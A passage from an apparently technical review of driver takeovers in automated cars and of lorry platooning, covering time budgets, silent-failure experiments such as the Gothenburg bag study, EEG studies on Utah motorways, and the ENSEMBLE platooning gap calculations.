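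The longer time does not necessarily mean worse driving, since waiting for a pedestrian may be the right thing to do. The simulator also recorded the car's movements only once a second, which is not often enough to capture quick corrections at the wheel. The small effect of the side tasks is easier to interpret, because both tasks involved listening and thinking but left the eyes and hands free, and Zhang and colleagues had also found little effect from such tasks. The result gives no reason to think that watching a film or typing a message is equally harmless.

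A driver who takes back control within three seconds may still be steering unsteadily half a minute later. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in *Transition to Manual* (2014) that drivers who resumed control from a highly automated car in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane.

Situation awareness also takes time to return. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each scene, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judged their relative speeds. They stopped getting better at placing the cars after about 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds. Someone who looks up from a phone may quickly see a car in the next lane without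 knowing how fast it is approaching. The participants only watched, so drivers who are also handling the car might need longer.

Speed alone is a poor target for designers because drivers who have little time or a heavy mental load sometimes respond quickly by braking or swerving too hard. A short average response time can therefore mean that the situation was dangerous. Zhang and colleagues argued that engineers should concentrate on giving drivers more time, for example with longer-range sensors, rather than on inventing new alerts.

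### How much time is enough

Researchers have recommended quite different time budgets. Liang and colleagues compared examples from eleven experiments that had tested budgets between 2 and 60 seconds, and the recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. In the ten that reported takeover times, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended budget left them another six seconds to complete the manoeuvre. The reviewers named this remaining time the takeover buffer:

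**time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer**

By this reasoning, most of the time drivers are given to take over should be for what happens after their first input. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten seconds, which would leave an average driver more than seven after that input. Regulators also set minimum takeover times for some systems.

The review proposes that the outcome improves as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, then peaks and slowly declines, forming an inverted U. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. If a request comes very early, they may see nothing wrong, take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

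The evidence that takeovers improve with a longer time budget is stronger than the evidence that they worsen when the budget is too long. Experiments have repeatedly found that very short budgets produce worse takeovers, while the review found that longer ones eventually stop improving safety. The proposed decline with long budgets comes largely from lost efficiency and comfort, which the reviewers combine with safety in a single outcome, so safety itself might only level off. The best budget is also uncertain, since older participants in one experiment preferred 45 seconds to 15. Nobody has yet tested the full range, and the reviewers call for experiments with budgets from far too short to far too long.

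### Warning in two stages

A system that can predict a problem could warn the driver twice, first to stop the side task and look at the road, and then to take control. This gives the driver time to rebuild situation awareness while the car is still driving itself, without pressure to act at once.

The interval between the warnings seems to matter. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment that looked for the best interval, *Effects of Time Interval and Request Modality on Driver Takeover Responses* (J. Zhang and four colleagues, 2025). With seven seconds, drivers were sufficiently aware of the traffic, performed well and were highly satisfied. With nine seconds, they paid more attention to the side task, so they wasted part of the extra time. This is one of the few results that support the falling side of the inverted U, because the longer interval made drivers less attentive, not just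 less comfortable.

Two-stage warnings suit planned takeovers, but offer much less when a load falls from the lorry in front.

### Adapting the time budget

An adaptive system would predict how long a particular driver needs to take over and time its request to match. A driver holding a phone in dense traffic would hear the request earlier than one watching an empty road. The car might base its prediction on the traffic around it, cameras that track the driver's gaze, and sensors that detect whether the driver's hands and feet are near the controls.

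Liang and colleagues used their experiment to derive a rule for setting the time budget. The system predicts the takeover time, then adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. A driver predicted to need two seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and one predicted to need four would get 9.30. Measured against the budgets participants had asked for, the rule's average error was 13% smaller than that of the fixed seven-second budget.

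This is weak support for adaptation, mainly because no participant drove with an adaptive budget. The participants generally wanted more than seven seconds, so a longer fixed budget might have matched their wishes nearly as well. The rule also has an odd step in the middle, where a driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.9 seconds would get 9.25 seconds, but a slower one with a prediction of 3.1 seconds would get only 8.4.

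In the same experiment, drivers did best when they had a buffer of five to six seconds. But the researchers did not vary the buffer directly. Everyone had seven seconds, so the drivers with five or six seconds left were those who had responded within one or two. They may have done well because they were alert or skilful, so a slower driver given the same buffer might not do as well.

Liang and colleagues report that Q. Li and colleagues (2021) tested the remaining time directly by comparing buffers of three, four, five and six seconds. Every driver completed the takeover, and the most popular choice was four seconds, which is shorter than the five to six seconds in the later experiment. However, drivers' preferences are a questionable guide to safety, since people may not realise how little of the traffic they have taken in.

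An adaptive time budget can only make better use of the time that the sensors provide. When another car suddenly cuts in, the system has to either brake or ask the driver to take over immediately, however slow it expects the driver to be.

### Sharing the steering wheel

In an ordinary takeover, control passes from the system to the driver in a single step. The system can instead fade out over several seconds, so that for a while both of them steer. In its simplest form, the car blends the two inputs:

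**steering angle = w × driver's input + (1 − w) × system's input**

The weight w given to the driver's steering rises from 0 to 1 during the transition. If the bend ahead requires the wheel to turn by 5 degrees and a startled driver turns it by 20, the blended angle when w is 0.25 is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 5, or 8.75 degrees. The car stays much closer to its lane than it would if the driver had full control, and the driver has a moment to correct the mistake.

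Many designs transfer control to the driver through the steering wheel. The system applies a force that the driver can feel and push against, which is called haptic shared control. In *Control Authority Transfer Method for Automated-to-Manual Driving Via a Shared Authority Mode*, Saito, Wada and Sonoda (2018) tested a version that adjusts this force according to how well the driver and the system are cooperating. They reported smoother transfers in a simulator.

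Blending helps only if the system can still determine where the car should go. If it misses an obstacle and holds the wheel straight while the driver tries to steer 8 degrees to the left, then with w at 0.25 the car turns by only 2 degrees. The blending that reduces a driver's mistakes also weakens a correct response. Shared steering is therefore better suited to a planned takeover on a clear road than to an emergency, and the driver needs a way to overrule the system immediately.

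A steadying force on the wheel may make driving smoother in the first half-minute after the driver takes over, but the driver still has to judge how fast the car in the next lane is approaching.

### From the simulator to the road

People in a simulator know that a request is coming. In the Delft experiments, participants received nine requests in one session, each within a minute, and had instructions to respond immediately. A driver on a real motorway may have gone an hour without a request and be half asleep. In Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, expecting a request made drivers about half a second faster, and practice made them about one second faster, so such experiments probably underestimate how long an unprepared person would take.

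The absence of danger may push the results the other way. Participants who know that nobody can get hurt have less reason to hurry, and they may become more absorbed in a side task than they would in a moving car, especially if the researcher has asked them to concentrate on it. These influences do not cancel out predictably.

Evidence from real cars is scarce, and only five of the 129 experiments in the meta-analysis used one. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half of the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis. Companies commonly test prototypes with trained drivers who watch the road. If these manufacturers did so, this average is a poor guide to how quickly a customer who is watching a film would take over.

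Alexander Eriksson, Victoria Banks and Neville Stanton made a closer comparison of simulator and road driving in a paper also titled *Transition to Manual* (2017). They asked 26 people in a simulator and 12 people in a Tesla on public roads to hand over and resume control when prompted. The transition times in the two settings were strongly correlated, which supports using simulators to study calm, planned takeovers. The researchers did not put an obstacle in front of the Tesla, so the comparison does not cover emergency takeovers.

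In *Motor Learning Affects Car-to-Driver Handover in Automated Vehicles* (2016), Holly Russell and colleagues had people on a test track take over a real car whose speed or steering response had changed since they last drove it. The drivers steered differently at first and needed time to adjust. Similar changes could occur in ordinary use, for example if a driver hands over control in slow traffic and gets it back at motorway speed.

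Zhang and colleagues expect simulators to show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. A handheld phone should therefore also delay a takeover on the road, but the delay may not be 1.33 seconds.

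## Experiments on monitoring and on failures without warning

Without a takeover request, the supervisor of a Level 2 car has to notice the hazard, realise that the car won't respond to it, and then steer or brake. A driver who is watching the road can still fail at the second step. If the car has slowed smoothly behind traffic all morning, the driver has good reason to expect it to slow for the next obstacle too, and may have two seconds left when it clearly hasn't. According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, a driver who has lost track of the road also needs time to catch up, which an unexpected failure may not allow.

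Reaction times to silent failures are also hard to measure because there is no takeover request to time from. Researchers must choose a starting point, such as the moment the hazard comes into view. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers react about half a second faster when they receive a request, but this may understate the benefit because averages can leave out drivers who never react.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, use "silent failure" more narrowly, only for malfunctions. SAE International also distinguishes malfunctions from design limits. Drivers can at least learn to expect design limits. DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, trained 16 drivers to recognise predictable failures. The drivers changed how they monitored the road before such failures, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner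 than when the failure was unpredictable.

### A bag in the lane

Trent Victor and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind, published in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). They recruited 106 drivers for three experiments on a test track near Gothenburg. The crash results come from the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments. Pipkorn and colleagues later used videos of those 76 drivers to time their reactions.

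Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 for 30 minutes, following another Volvo along a rural road at up to 70 km/h. A robot controlled the car in front, and there was no other traffic. A safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation. This "Wizard of Oz" method let the researchers present a highly reliable system that did not yet exist as a product.

The researchers did a lot to keep participants alert. They told them to supervise throughout and intervene whenever necessary, and gave examples of things the car could not handle, including potholes and objects in the lane. Sixteen participants received this in writing, and the other 60 had classroom training. A test leader, also in the back seat, watched the driver's eyes on video and triggered a dashboard message after long or repeated glances away. Drivers who ignored it got a stronger reminder. Thirty of the drivers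 also had to keep their hands on the wheel. If they let go, a message appeared after five seconds, and a sound was added after ten.

After half an hour, the participant's car rounded a bend and came over a crest, and the participant could see either a rubbish bag or an inflatable dummy car in the lane about 206 metres, or 11 seconds, ahead. The vehicle in front soon hid the object again, then swerved out of the lane when the participant's car was about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. The participant's car did not brake, steer away or give a warning.

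Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. They were spread across all the groups.

| | Hit the dummy car | Hit the rubbish bag |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel required | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Hands on the wheel not required | 3 of 15 | 9 of 31 |

People hit the dummy car about as often (27%) as the bag (28%), so the main explanation cannot be that drivers reasonably decided to run over the bag.

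The experiments are better evidence of how a supervisor can fail than of how often it happens, and the 28% does not estimate how often drivers would crash in traffic. With 76 people, statistical uncertainty alone leaves a range of roughly 19% to 39%. The participants also knew they were in an experiment, with an empty road and two staff in the back, so they may have felt safer than they would on a motorway. All 76 were supervising automation, so there was no group driving by hand to show how many people would have hit the object anyway.

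### Looking without being ready

Nearly all the drivers who crashed were watching the road. Only one of the 76 participants looked away in the last two seconds. Once the object came into view, drivers who crashed and drivers who avoided it spent similar shares of their time looking ahead, more than 90% for most of the approach.

About a third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel, nearly half never started to steer, and none braked. All the drivers who avoided the object had their hands on the wheel and had begun to steer at least a second before they reached it.

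Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they had trusted the automation to handle the object. Pipkorn and colleagues classed 46 as having high trust, and all 21 who crashed were among them. The typical high-trust driver began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the object (about 21 metres away at 70 km/h), and the typical low-trust driver 1.9 seconds before (about 37 metres). In an earlier analysis that they cite, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise.

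These ratings are weak evidence because a driver who has just hit a rubbish bag may say "I trusted the car" to explain what happened. For this reason, Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link between trust and crashing only as an association. High trust did not always lead to a crash, as 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. They tended to show surprise earlier than those who crashed, but the difference did not pass the strict statistical test the researchers had set.

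Still, expectation is a plausible mechanism, and simple geometry shows why it costs so much time. An approaching object looks larger and larger, an effect called looming. At long range, its apparent size grows at roughly this rate:

**growth in apparent size = width × speed ÷ distance²**

When a driver approaches a car 1.8 metres wide at 70 km/h, its image widens by about 0.6 degrees per second at 60 metres and 2.2 degrees per second at 30 metres. Halving the distance makes the image grow four times as fast, so most of the growth comes when it is nearly too late to act. Drivers who steer and brake for themselves respond early to this growth, called looming, but those who expect the car to respond may tolerate more of it before they act.

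Giulio Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues saw this delay in a simulator, in *How do drivers respond to silent automation failures?* (2019). Participants' adaptive cruise control failed to respond when the vehicle ahead braked. These participants braked later than people using conventional cruise control, who knew that their car would never slow down by itself.

Looking away earlier in the drive may also have played a part. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), Emma Tivesten and colleagues found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half-hour. Just before the crest, drivers in this group were looking at the road about 70% of the time, compared with 86% for the others. The reminders and the object itself made them look at the road again, but perhaps didn't restore the habit of predicting what the car in front would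 do.

A camera that checks only whether a driver is looking ahead would have detected almost nothing wrong in the final seconds. Drivers have to watch the road to supervise, but where they look cannot show whether they understand that it is time to act.

### Whether hands on the wheel or a warning would help

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference in the Gothenburg experiment. Drivers who had to hold it did not start to steer any sooner than the others, and 30% of them crashed, compared with 26% of the others. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but holding the wheel evidently does not guarantee that a driver will steer.

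The answer may differ when the steering fails, because a driver who is holding the wheel may counter-steer by reflex when the car suddenly pulls to one side, before working out what has happened. Such failures are realistic. For the simulator experiment in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, researchers recorded a Volkswagen and a Tesla steering themselves along a winding country road, then used the recordings to program a simulated car to drift into the oncoming lane on a bend. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite a 2017 experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which the car drifted out of its lane without warning. More drivers intervened successfully when the system responded to ignored attention reminders by requiring hands on the wheel.

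Holding the wheel is also different from steering. In manual driving, the eyes constantly guide the arms, and automatic steering breaks this link. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an obstacle experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers with automatic steering looked further down the road than manual drivers did, but strayed further sideways and came closer to a collision when they took over.

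A warning seems to matter more than hand position. Pipkorn's thesis, *The automation effect* (2020), compares the Gothenburg results with a separate test-track experiment in which drivers did not have to supervise, but the car issued a takeover request shortly before the hazard became visible. Every driver took control, none collided, and they drove much as they did after a period of manual driving. The comparison is imperfect because the second experiment used shorter periods of automation (less than 15 minutes) and drivers already had control when they met the hazard. Still, the drivers who had been allowed to stop watching did better than those who had been watching all along, which is hard to explain if only attention to the road matters.

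Warnings still cannot solve the problem of silent failures, because a car cannot warn of a bag that it has not detected.

### Brain activity on Utah motorways

Research on public roads has produced more reassuring results. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2023), Strayer, Cooper and colleagues at the University of Utah followed 30 commuters who had never used partial automation. Each commuter drove one of five Level 2 models from Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo and Nissan in a test session of about five hours, took the car home for six to eight weeks, and then repeated the session.

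In both sessions, participants drove on two motorways near Salt Lake City, by hand and with the automation switched on. I-15 is straight and busy, while I-80 winds through mountains. The researchers measured brain activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. They looked at slow waves at the front of the head, which strengthen with mental effort, and slightly faster waves towards the back, which weaken when a person is visually engaged.

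Partial automation made no detectable difference to either signal, before or after the weeks of practice. This agrees with the earlier study *This is your brain on autopilot*, in which McDonnell, Simmons and colleagues (2023) tested 71 drivers on the same motorways. Their Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no difference" and "some difference", favoured no difference.

The EEG could detect large changes, since brain waves at the back of the head were about four times as strong when people closed their eyes in a parked car. It did not reliably distinguish driving from doing a memory task while parked, although it picked up greater visual engagement on the winding I-80. The null result is therefore good evidence against a large drop in engagement, but the EEG could have missed a small one.

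The participants also did a detection task. A device on the forearm vibrated every three to five seconds, and they pressed a button against the steering wheel as soon as they felt it. People respond more slowly when something else occupies their minds. Responses took an average of 354 milliseconds in a parked car and 450 while driving.

| | First session | After six to eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
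| I-15, driving by hand | 431 ms | 419 ms |
| I-15, partial automation | 476 ms | 439 ms |
| I-80, driving by hand | 435 ms | 434 ms |
| I-80, partial automation | 483 ms | 479 ms |

Drivers responded more slowly with the automation on, which one would not expect if supervising were easy. Strayer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people may pay more attention to the road under partial automation than when driving by hand. After practice, the extra delay fell from 45 to 20 milliseconds on I-15, which they interpret as a decline in attention, but the delay barely changed on the more difficult I-80.

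The measurements fit this interpretation but don't prove it. Slow responses show that a driver's mind is busy, but a new user could be thinking about the dashboard symbols, wondering what the car will do next, or daydreaming. The decline on the I-15 could equally mean that drivers had learned to use the system with less effort. Even after practice, they responded more slowly with automation than without it, so by this measure their attention had moved towards its level in manual driving but had not fallen below it.

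### Six weeks without an experimenter

An experimenter rode in the car during the Utah test sessions to look after the equipment, and Strayer and colleagues acknowledge that this could have changed how people drove. In the weeks between sessions, participants commuted alone while cameras recorded them.

Recordings of ordinary driving are hard to interpret because drivers choose when to use automation, often on easier roads. The researchers therefore had each participant drive by hand on one randomly chosen day a week. They compared that day with another day of similar weather when the participant could use the automation.

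Drivers used the automation more than 70% of the time, and less when conditions were demanding. They showed no more fatigue or fidgeting than when driving by hand. The cars issued more warnings as the weeks went by, which suggests people were watching less strictly, though they may also have learned which warnings they could safely tolerate. Drivers also did more secondary tasks over time, whether or not they were using the automation, so they may simply have become comfortable in an unfamiliar car.

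In surveys during the same weeks, however, participants said they were growing more comfortable letting their minds wander and not monitoring the automation closely. They also did more unrelated things while it was on, by their own account, but said they were aware of the risks and selective about when they used it.

### Do the findings conflict?

The presence of an experimenter cannot explain why the results from Utah look better than those from Gothenburg. More than a quarter of the Gothenburg drivers crashed even though two staff members were behind them, one of whom was checking the drivers' eyes.

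Length of exposure doesn't explain it in any simple way either. The danger doesn't come only from habits that take weeks to form, because a smooth 30-minute drive was apparently enough for many of the Swedish drivers to expect the car to avoid an object, even though they had been taught that it might not. Six weeks of commuting could strengthen that expectation, or correct it if the car makes enough visible mistakes, but the Utah study did not test which happened.

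Some of the difference could come from averaging, which can hide a problem that affects only a minority. The Utah analysis looked for a shift across 30 people, whereas the crashes in Gothenburg involved about a quarter of the drivers. Just before the crest, the drivers who went on to crash were looking at the road 16 percentage points less than the others. The average for all 76 drivers would have been about 82%, only four points below the average for those who avoided the object.

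The two teams mostly measured different things, though. The Utah team measured how mentally and visually engaged people were on ordinary motorways, while Victor and colleagues measured whether people acted when the car failed to. The studies overlap on whether supervisors can keep looking at the road, and they broadly agree that most can. But a driver can watch a bag intently and still hit it because they are waiting for the car to steer round it. Victor and colleagues recorded no brain activity and the Utah team staged no failures, so neither study can show whether an EEG would have identified the drivers who hit the bag.

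## Platooning: what the following driver gives up

On the Gothenburg test track, drivers had about three seconds to avoid the object after the car in front swerved away. In a close platoon, a driver may have less than one second to react when the lorry ahead brakes hard. A following driver can therefore supervise perfectly and still be unable to prevent a crash.

Lorries in a platoon drive close together because those behind meet less air resistance and burn less fuel, and the line takes up less road. In the simplest arrangement, the following lorry controls its own speed and the driver steers, which is Level 1 automation. Adding automatic lane centring would make it Level 2, and the driver would still have to take over if the system failed.

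The European project ENSEMBLE (2018 to 2022) designed a system that lets lorries of different makes join the same platoon. *Final Version Functional specification for white-label truck* (Mascalchi, Willemsen and colleagues, 2022) sets out what each lorry must measure, broadcast and do.

### Radar, radio and speed control

Ordinary adaptive cruise control uses sensors such as radar to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast it is changing, so it can respond only after that vehicle has begun to slow. If a lorry brakes at 3 m/s², it has slowed by only 1.5 m/s after half a second, and the gap behind it has shrunk by less than 40 centimetres.

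In a platoon, each lorry broadcasts a radio message every 50 milliseconds. ENSEMBLE's *Platooning protocol definition and Communication strategy* uses ITS-G5, a standard for short-range radio between vehicles. Each message contains the lorry's position, length, speed and current acceleration, and the acceleration its driver or computer has just demanded. The demanded acceleration is the earliest sign of braking, because the lorry can send it before its brakes have built up any force.

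Cooperative adaptive cruise control combines the radar and radio data. ENSEMBLE leaves the exact method to each manufacturer, but a simplified version looks like this:

**acceleration = a × gap error + b × speed difference + acceleration demanded by the lorry ahead**

The gap error is the actual gap minus the desired one, and the speed difference is the speed of the lorry ahead minus the follower's. The positive numbers a and b set how strongly the follower corrects each error. When the lorry ahead receives a command to brake at 3 m/s², the gap error and speed difference are still zero, but the last term makes the follower brake at 3 m/s² almost at once. The radar then helps correct any remaining small errors.

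A lorry that brakes in response to a radio message must check that the message came from the vehicle directly ahead. It uses the sender's satellite position and length to calculate the distance to the sender's tail, then compares the result with its radar reading. If the sender's front bumper is 60 metres ahead and the sender is 16 metres long, its tail should be 44 metres ahead. Mascalchi and colleagues suggest a tolerance of about 5 metres, so a radar reading of 42 metres would count as a match. If another vehicle is driving in the next lane at nearly the same distance as the sender, the system waits until the two have moved apart.

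### Joining, holding the gap and leaving

To join a platoon, the driver switches on the function and the lorry searches for another lorry ahead to follow. The two lorries exchange a request, a reply and the keys for encrypting their messages, and the new lorry closes up to the time gap its driver has chosen. A lorry that cannot keep up on a hill sends a request forward for a lower speed or gentler acceleration. Each lorry ahead compares the request with its own limits and passes on the stricter of the two, until a request reaches the leader.

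Lorries in a platoon have to open gaps gently because their speed differences add up. If four lorries all widen their gaps at once, each travelling 3 km/h slower than the one in front, the last is 9 km/h slower than the first, and the traffic behind it has to brake. ENSEMBLE therefore limits braking during this manoeuvre to 0.5 m/s² and the speed difference to 10 km/h.

The lorries can also widen their gaps one at a time. In a simulation of three lorries travelling at 80 km/h, each waited for the one ahead to finish before widening its own gap by 10 metres. This took about 40 seconds, during which the platoon covered roughly 900 metres. A platoon that widened its gaps this way for an icy road would need almost a kilometre's warning.

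Drivers leave the platoon by pressing a button or steering out of the line. When a lorry in the middle leaves, it disconnects from both neighbours, and the remaining lorries continue as separate platoons or single vehicles. At ENSEMBLE's supervised time gaps of 1.4 to 1.6 seconds, the lorry does not have to drop back before it disconnects, though in a closer platoon it would need to open the gap first.

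### Keeping small disturbances small

On a busy motorway, one driver touches the brakes and, a dozen cars back, somebody comes to a halt. Each driver reacts a little late and has to brake slightly harder than the driver in front. A platoon that avoids this has string stability, which means that a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one lorry to the next. For small changes of speed, engineers can write the condition as:

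**|Vᵢ(ω)| ÷ |Vᵢ₋₁(ω)| ≤ 1, for every frequency ω**

Here i is a lorry's position in the line, counted from the front, so lorry i − 1 is directly ahead of lorry i. V is the size of a lorry's speed fluctuations, and ω is their frequency. The condition must hold for every ω because a controller might smooth out slow changes of speed but amplify quick ones.

Suppose the first of seven lorries varies its speed by 2 km/h. If each follower amplifies the variation by 10%, the last lorry's speed varies by 2 × 1.1⁶, or about 3.5 km/h. If each follower reduces it by 10%, the last lorry's speed varies by only about 1.1 km/h. The driver of any one lorry would hardly notice the difference between these two platoons, so supervisors would struggle to detect a lack of string stability.

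Radio helps because followers can begin to brake before a speed difference builds up, so they do not have to make up for a late start. ENSEMBLE also requires each lorry to brake no harder than it needs to keep its time gap. But string stability does not guarantee that the lorries can make an emergency stop without colliding. The formula describes small fluctuations that the brakes can easily correct, whereas in an emergency stop a lorry may already be braking as hard as it can.

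### Why the driver cannot be the emergency brake

At 53 mph (23.7 m/s), a time gap of 0.8 seconds is 19 metres. If the lorry ahead makes an emergency stop and the follower brakes equally hard, both need the same distance to stop once they start braking. The gap shrinks only because the follower starts later:

**distance lost = speed × delay**

With a radio delay of 0.1 seconds, the follower travels 2.4 metres before braking and stops 16.6 metres behind the lead lorry. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 35.5 metres before braking, nearly twice the available gap. If both lorries brake at 5 m/s², they collide about 3.3 seconds after the first one starts to brake. By then the driver has been braking for nearly two seconds, but the follower is still travelling about 17 mph faster than the lorry it hits.

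Driving more slowly does not solve the problem, because at a fixed time gap the distance between the vehicles shrinks in proportion to the speed. At any speed, the driver avoids the crash only if the delay is shorter than the time gap. With a gap of 0.8 seconds, the driver would have to notice the braking, realise that the automation is not responding, and press the pedal within that time. In the takeover experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds.

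The driver of the following lorry therefore cannot be the fallback for emergency braking at that gap, but is still responsible for steering and watching the road. Watching is also harder than usual because the trailer in front blocks most of the view, whereas a driver in ordinary traffic can often see brake lights several vehicles ahead and start to slow early.

### When the brakes are unequal

The radio delay would matter most if all lorries had identical brakes. In practice, a heavily loaded lorry on worn tyres may follow a nearly empty one on new tyres. The follower then needs room for its longer stopping distance as well as for the delay:

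**gap needed = speed × delay + (speed² ÷ 2) × (1 ÷ follower's braking − 1 ÷ leader's braking)**

Mascalchi and colleagues simulated emergency stops from 90 km/h on a dry road, with the lorry ahead braking at 8 m/s², about the hardest a lorry can brake. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the formula nearly matches their simulations, in which the lorries stopped 1 to 2.5 metres apart.

| Follower's braking | Time gap needed | Distance at 90 km/h |
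|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 0.3 s | 7.5 m |
| 7 m/s² | 0.5 s | 12.5 m |
| 6 m/s² | 0.8 s | 20 m |
| 5 m/s² | 1.2 s | 30 m |
| 4 m/s² | 1.8 s | 45 m |

European roadworthiness tests only require lorries to brake at about 5 m/s², so a lorry that just passes would need a gap of 1.2 seconds, even if it braked automatically after a delay of only 0.2 seconds. Tyres alone can make a similar difference. On a wet road at 80 km/h, a 40-tonne lorry may need up to 25 metres more to stop on tyres with the worst grip rating than on those with the best.

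A lorry could choose a safe gap if it knew how well it could brake at that moment. Mascalchi and colleagues found no sensor or algorithm that could reliably estimate this, and identified the lack of one as a major obstacle to close platooning. A tyre's grip is easy to measure when the wheels are about to lock, but by then the lorry is already making an emergency stop. Platooning can also weaken the brakes, because a lorry in another's slipstream gets less air to cool them, and overheated brakes lose force.

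### Two stages in the European design

ENSEMBLE's engineers first planned to keep the driver responsible at a gap of 0.8 seconds, the starting level in the project's *V1 Platooning use-cases, scenario definition and platooning levels* (2018). The project's safety analysts put that level in the most demanding risk class of ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. They expected drivers to get used to automatic speed control, so that their average reaction time to a failure such as a loss of braking might rise above two seconds. Meeting that class's requirements would have taken more development than a first product could justify.

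*V2 Platooning use cases, scenario definition and Platooning Levels* (Willemsen, Schmeitz and colleagues, 2022) defined two levels to replace it. The Platooning Support Function keeps a driver in every lorry and lengthens the gap. The Platooning Autonomous Function keeps the gap short and needs a driver only in the first lorry.

| | Support function | Autonomous function |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | In every lorry | Required only in the first |
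| Time gap | 1.4 to 1.6 s | 0.3 s or more, depending on the brakes |
| Speed of the following lorry | System | System |
| Steering of the following lorry | Driver, with optional lane centring | System |
| Fallback in the following lorry | Driver | System |
| Stage of development | Tested with seven makes of lorry | Specified on paper |

Neither of the two levels relies on a driver to take over when the gap is too short for a human to react. The step between them is large, because the second level needs following lorries that can drive themselves and have sensors covering every direction.

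### The support function

With a gap of 1.5 seconds, the driver of the following lorry has a real chance of preventing a crash. The system normally limits its own braking to 3.5 m/s², which would not prevent a collision if the lorry ahead braked at 8 m/s² from 53 mph. But if the driver sees the danger and brakes at 8 m/s² after two seconds, the following lorry stops with about 11 metres to spare, assuming a radio delay of 0.1 seconds and brakes that respond instantly.

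If the automatic braking fails completely, the driver who takes two seconds to react hits the lorry ahead, because even the longer gap is only 1.5 seconds. That gap therefore protects a slow driver only when the automation does part of the braking. ENSEMBLE's *Final version Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept* (2022) includes failed braking, along with unintended braking, unintended acceleration and a following driver who does not steer.

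The designers gave two further reasons for considering the support function safer. Radio can trigger a collision warning before the sensors detect that the lorry ahead is slowing, which gives the driver more time. They also expected that drivers would not come to rely fully on a system that can brake only moderately. The second reason is weaker, because few journeys include an emergency stop and a driver could use the system for months without reaching its limit. The late braking that Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found with adaptive cruise control also suggests that drivers can come to rely on a support system.

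When a lorry loses radio contact with a partner for 150 milliseconds, or three messages in a row, it splits from that partner. Its radar still works, so it can continue on ordinary cruise control, and the system tells the driver to take over speed control if necessary. Two missing messages do not trigger the timeout, so if one of them contained a request to split that was sent only once, the request is lost. After testing, the project's engineers suggested repeating such information over several messages.

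When a car cuts in, the lorry behind it switches to ordinary adaptive cruise control and opens the gap, but stays in radio contact with the platoon. The first moments are the most dangerous. If a 4.5-metre car moves into the middle of a 35.5-metre gap, it leaves about 15.5 metres in front of the following lorry, or 0.65 seconds at 53 mph. The car probably sends no radio messages, so the lorry gets no advance notice of the car's braking. Until the lorry drops back, the gap is too short for its driver to act as the fallback, as they could before the car cut in.

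A longer gap also removes much of the reason for platooning. ENSEMBLE's *Multibrand Truck Platooning* reports no fuel saving at a gap of about 1.5 seconds, because lorries already drive at similar distances. The project's economic analysis found a direct business case for fleet owners only in the autonomous function, mainly because it saves on drivers. Hauliers therefore have little financial reason to buy the stage in which a human can act as the fallback.

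### The autonomous function

In the autonomous platooning function, a human drives the first lorry and up to two others drive themselves behind it. The lead driver chooses the route and is responsible for obeying traffic rules. The following lorries have to avoid collisions on their own, including with a pedestrian who steps out after the first lorry has passed. Anyone riding in a following lorry is a passenger, although the person in the last lorry can ask to take control and leave the platoon.

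The lead driver gives up much less than a following driver but takes on new work. They approve new members and lane changes, and must allow for the length of the whole platoon when merging. At roadworks, the lead driver can also switch the followers into a mode that ignores the lane markings and traces the path of the lorry ahead. A platoon of this kind therefore moves the human from the back of the line to the front, with a clear view and an ordinary driving task.

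NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, published a study of the hazards in two platooning concepts. Both had a fully responsible driver in the lead lorry, according to Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021). The researchers looked for electronic faults and for situations the designers had not foreseen, in which everything still works as designed. If the following lorry has no one on board, nobody is there to catch the silent failures that such situations can cause.

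Losing radio contact is more serious here than in the support function. An unmanned lorry relies on the one ahead to lead it through traffic, so it cannot continue alone. With a 0.3-second gap at 90 km/h, it is only 7.5 metres behind, and it covers half that distance during the 150-millisecond timeout used in the support function. The specification requires a minimal risk manoeuvre when the system detects a hazard, which presumably includes a lost connection.

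If a car cuts in, the following lorry has to open the gap for it without help. The lorry can do this smoothly if the car announces its path by radio, but may brake more abruptly if it has to rely on its own sensors. If the car is only crossing to an exit, the lorry does not drop all the way back.

### Forty-five minutes behind a trailer

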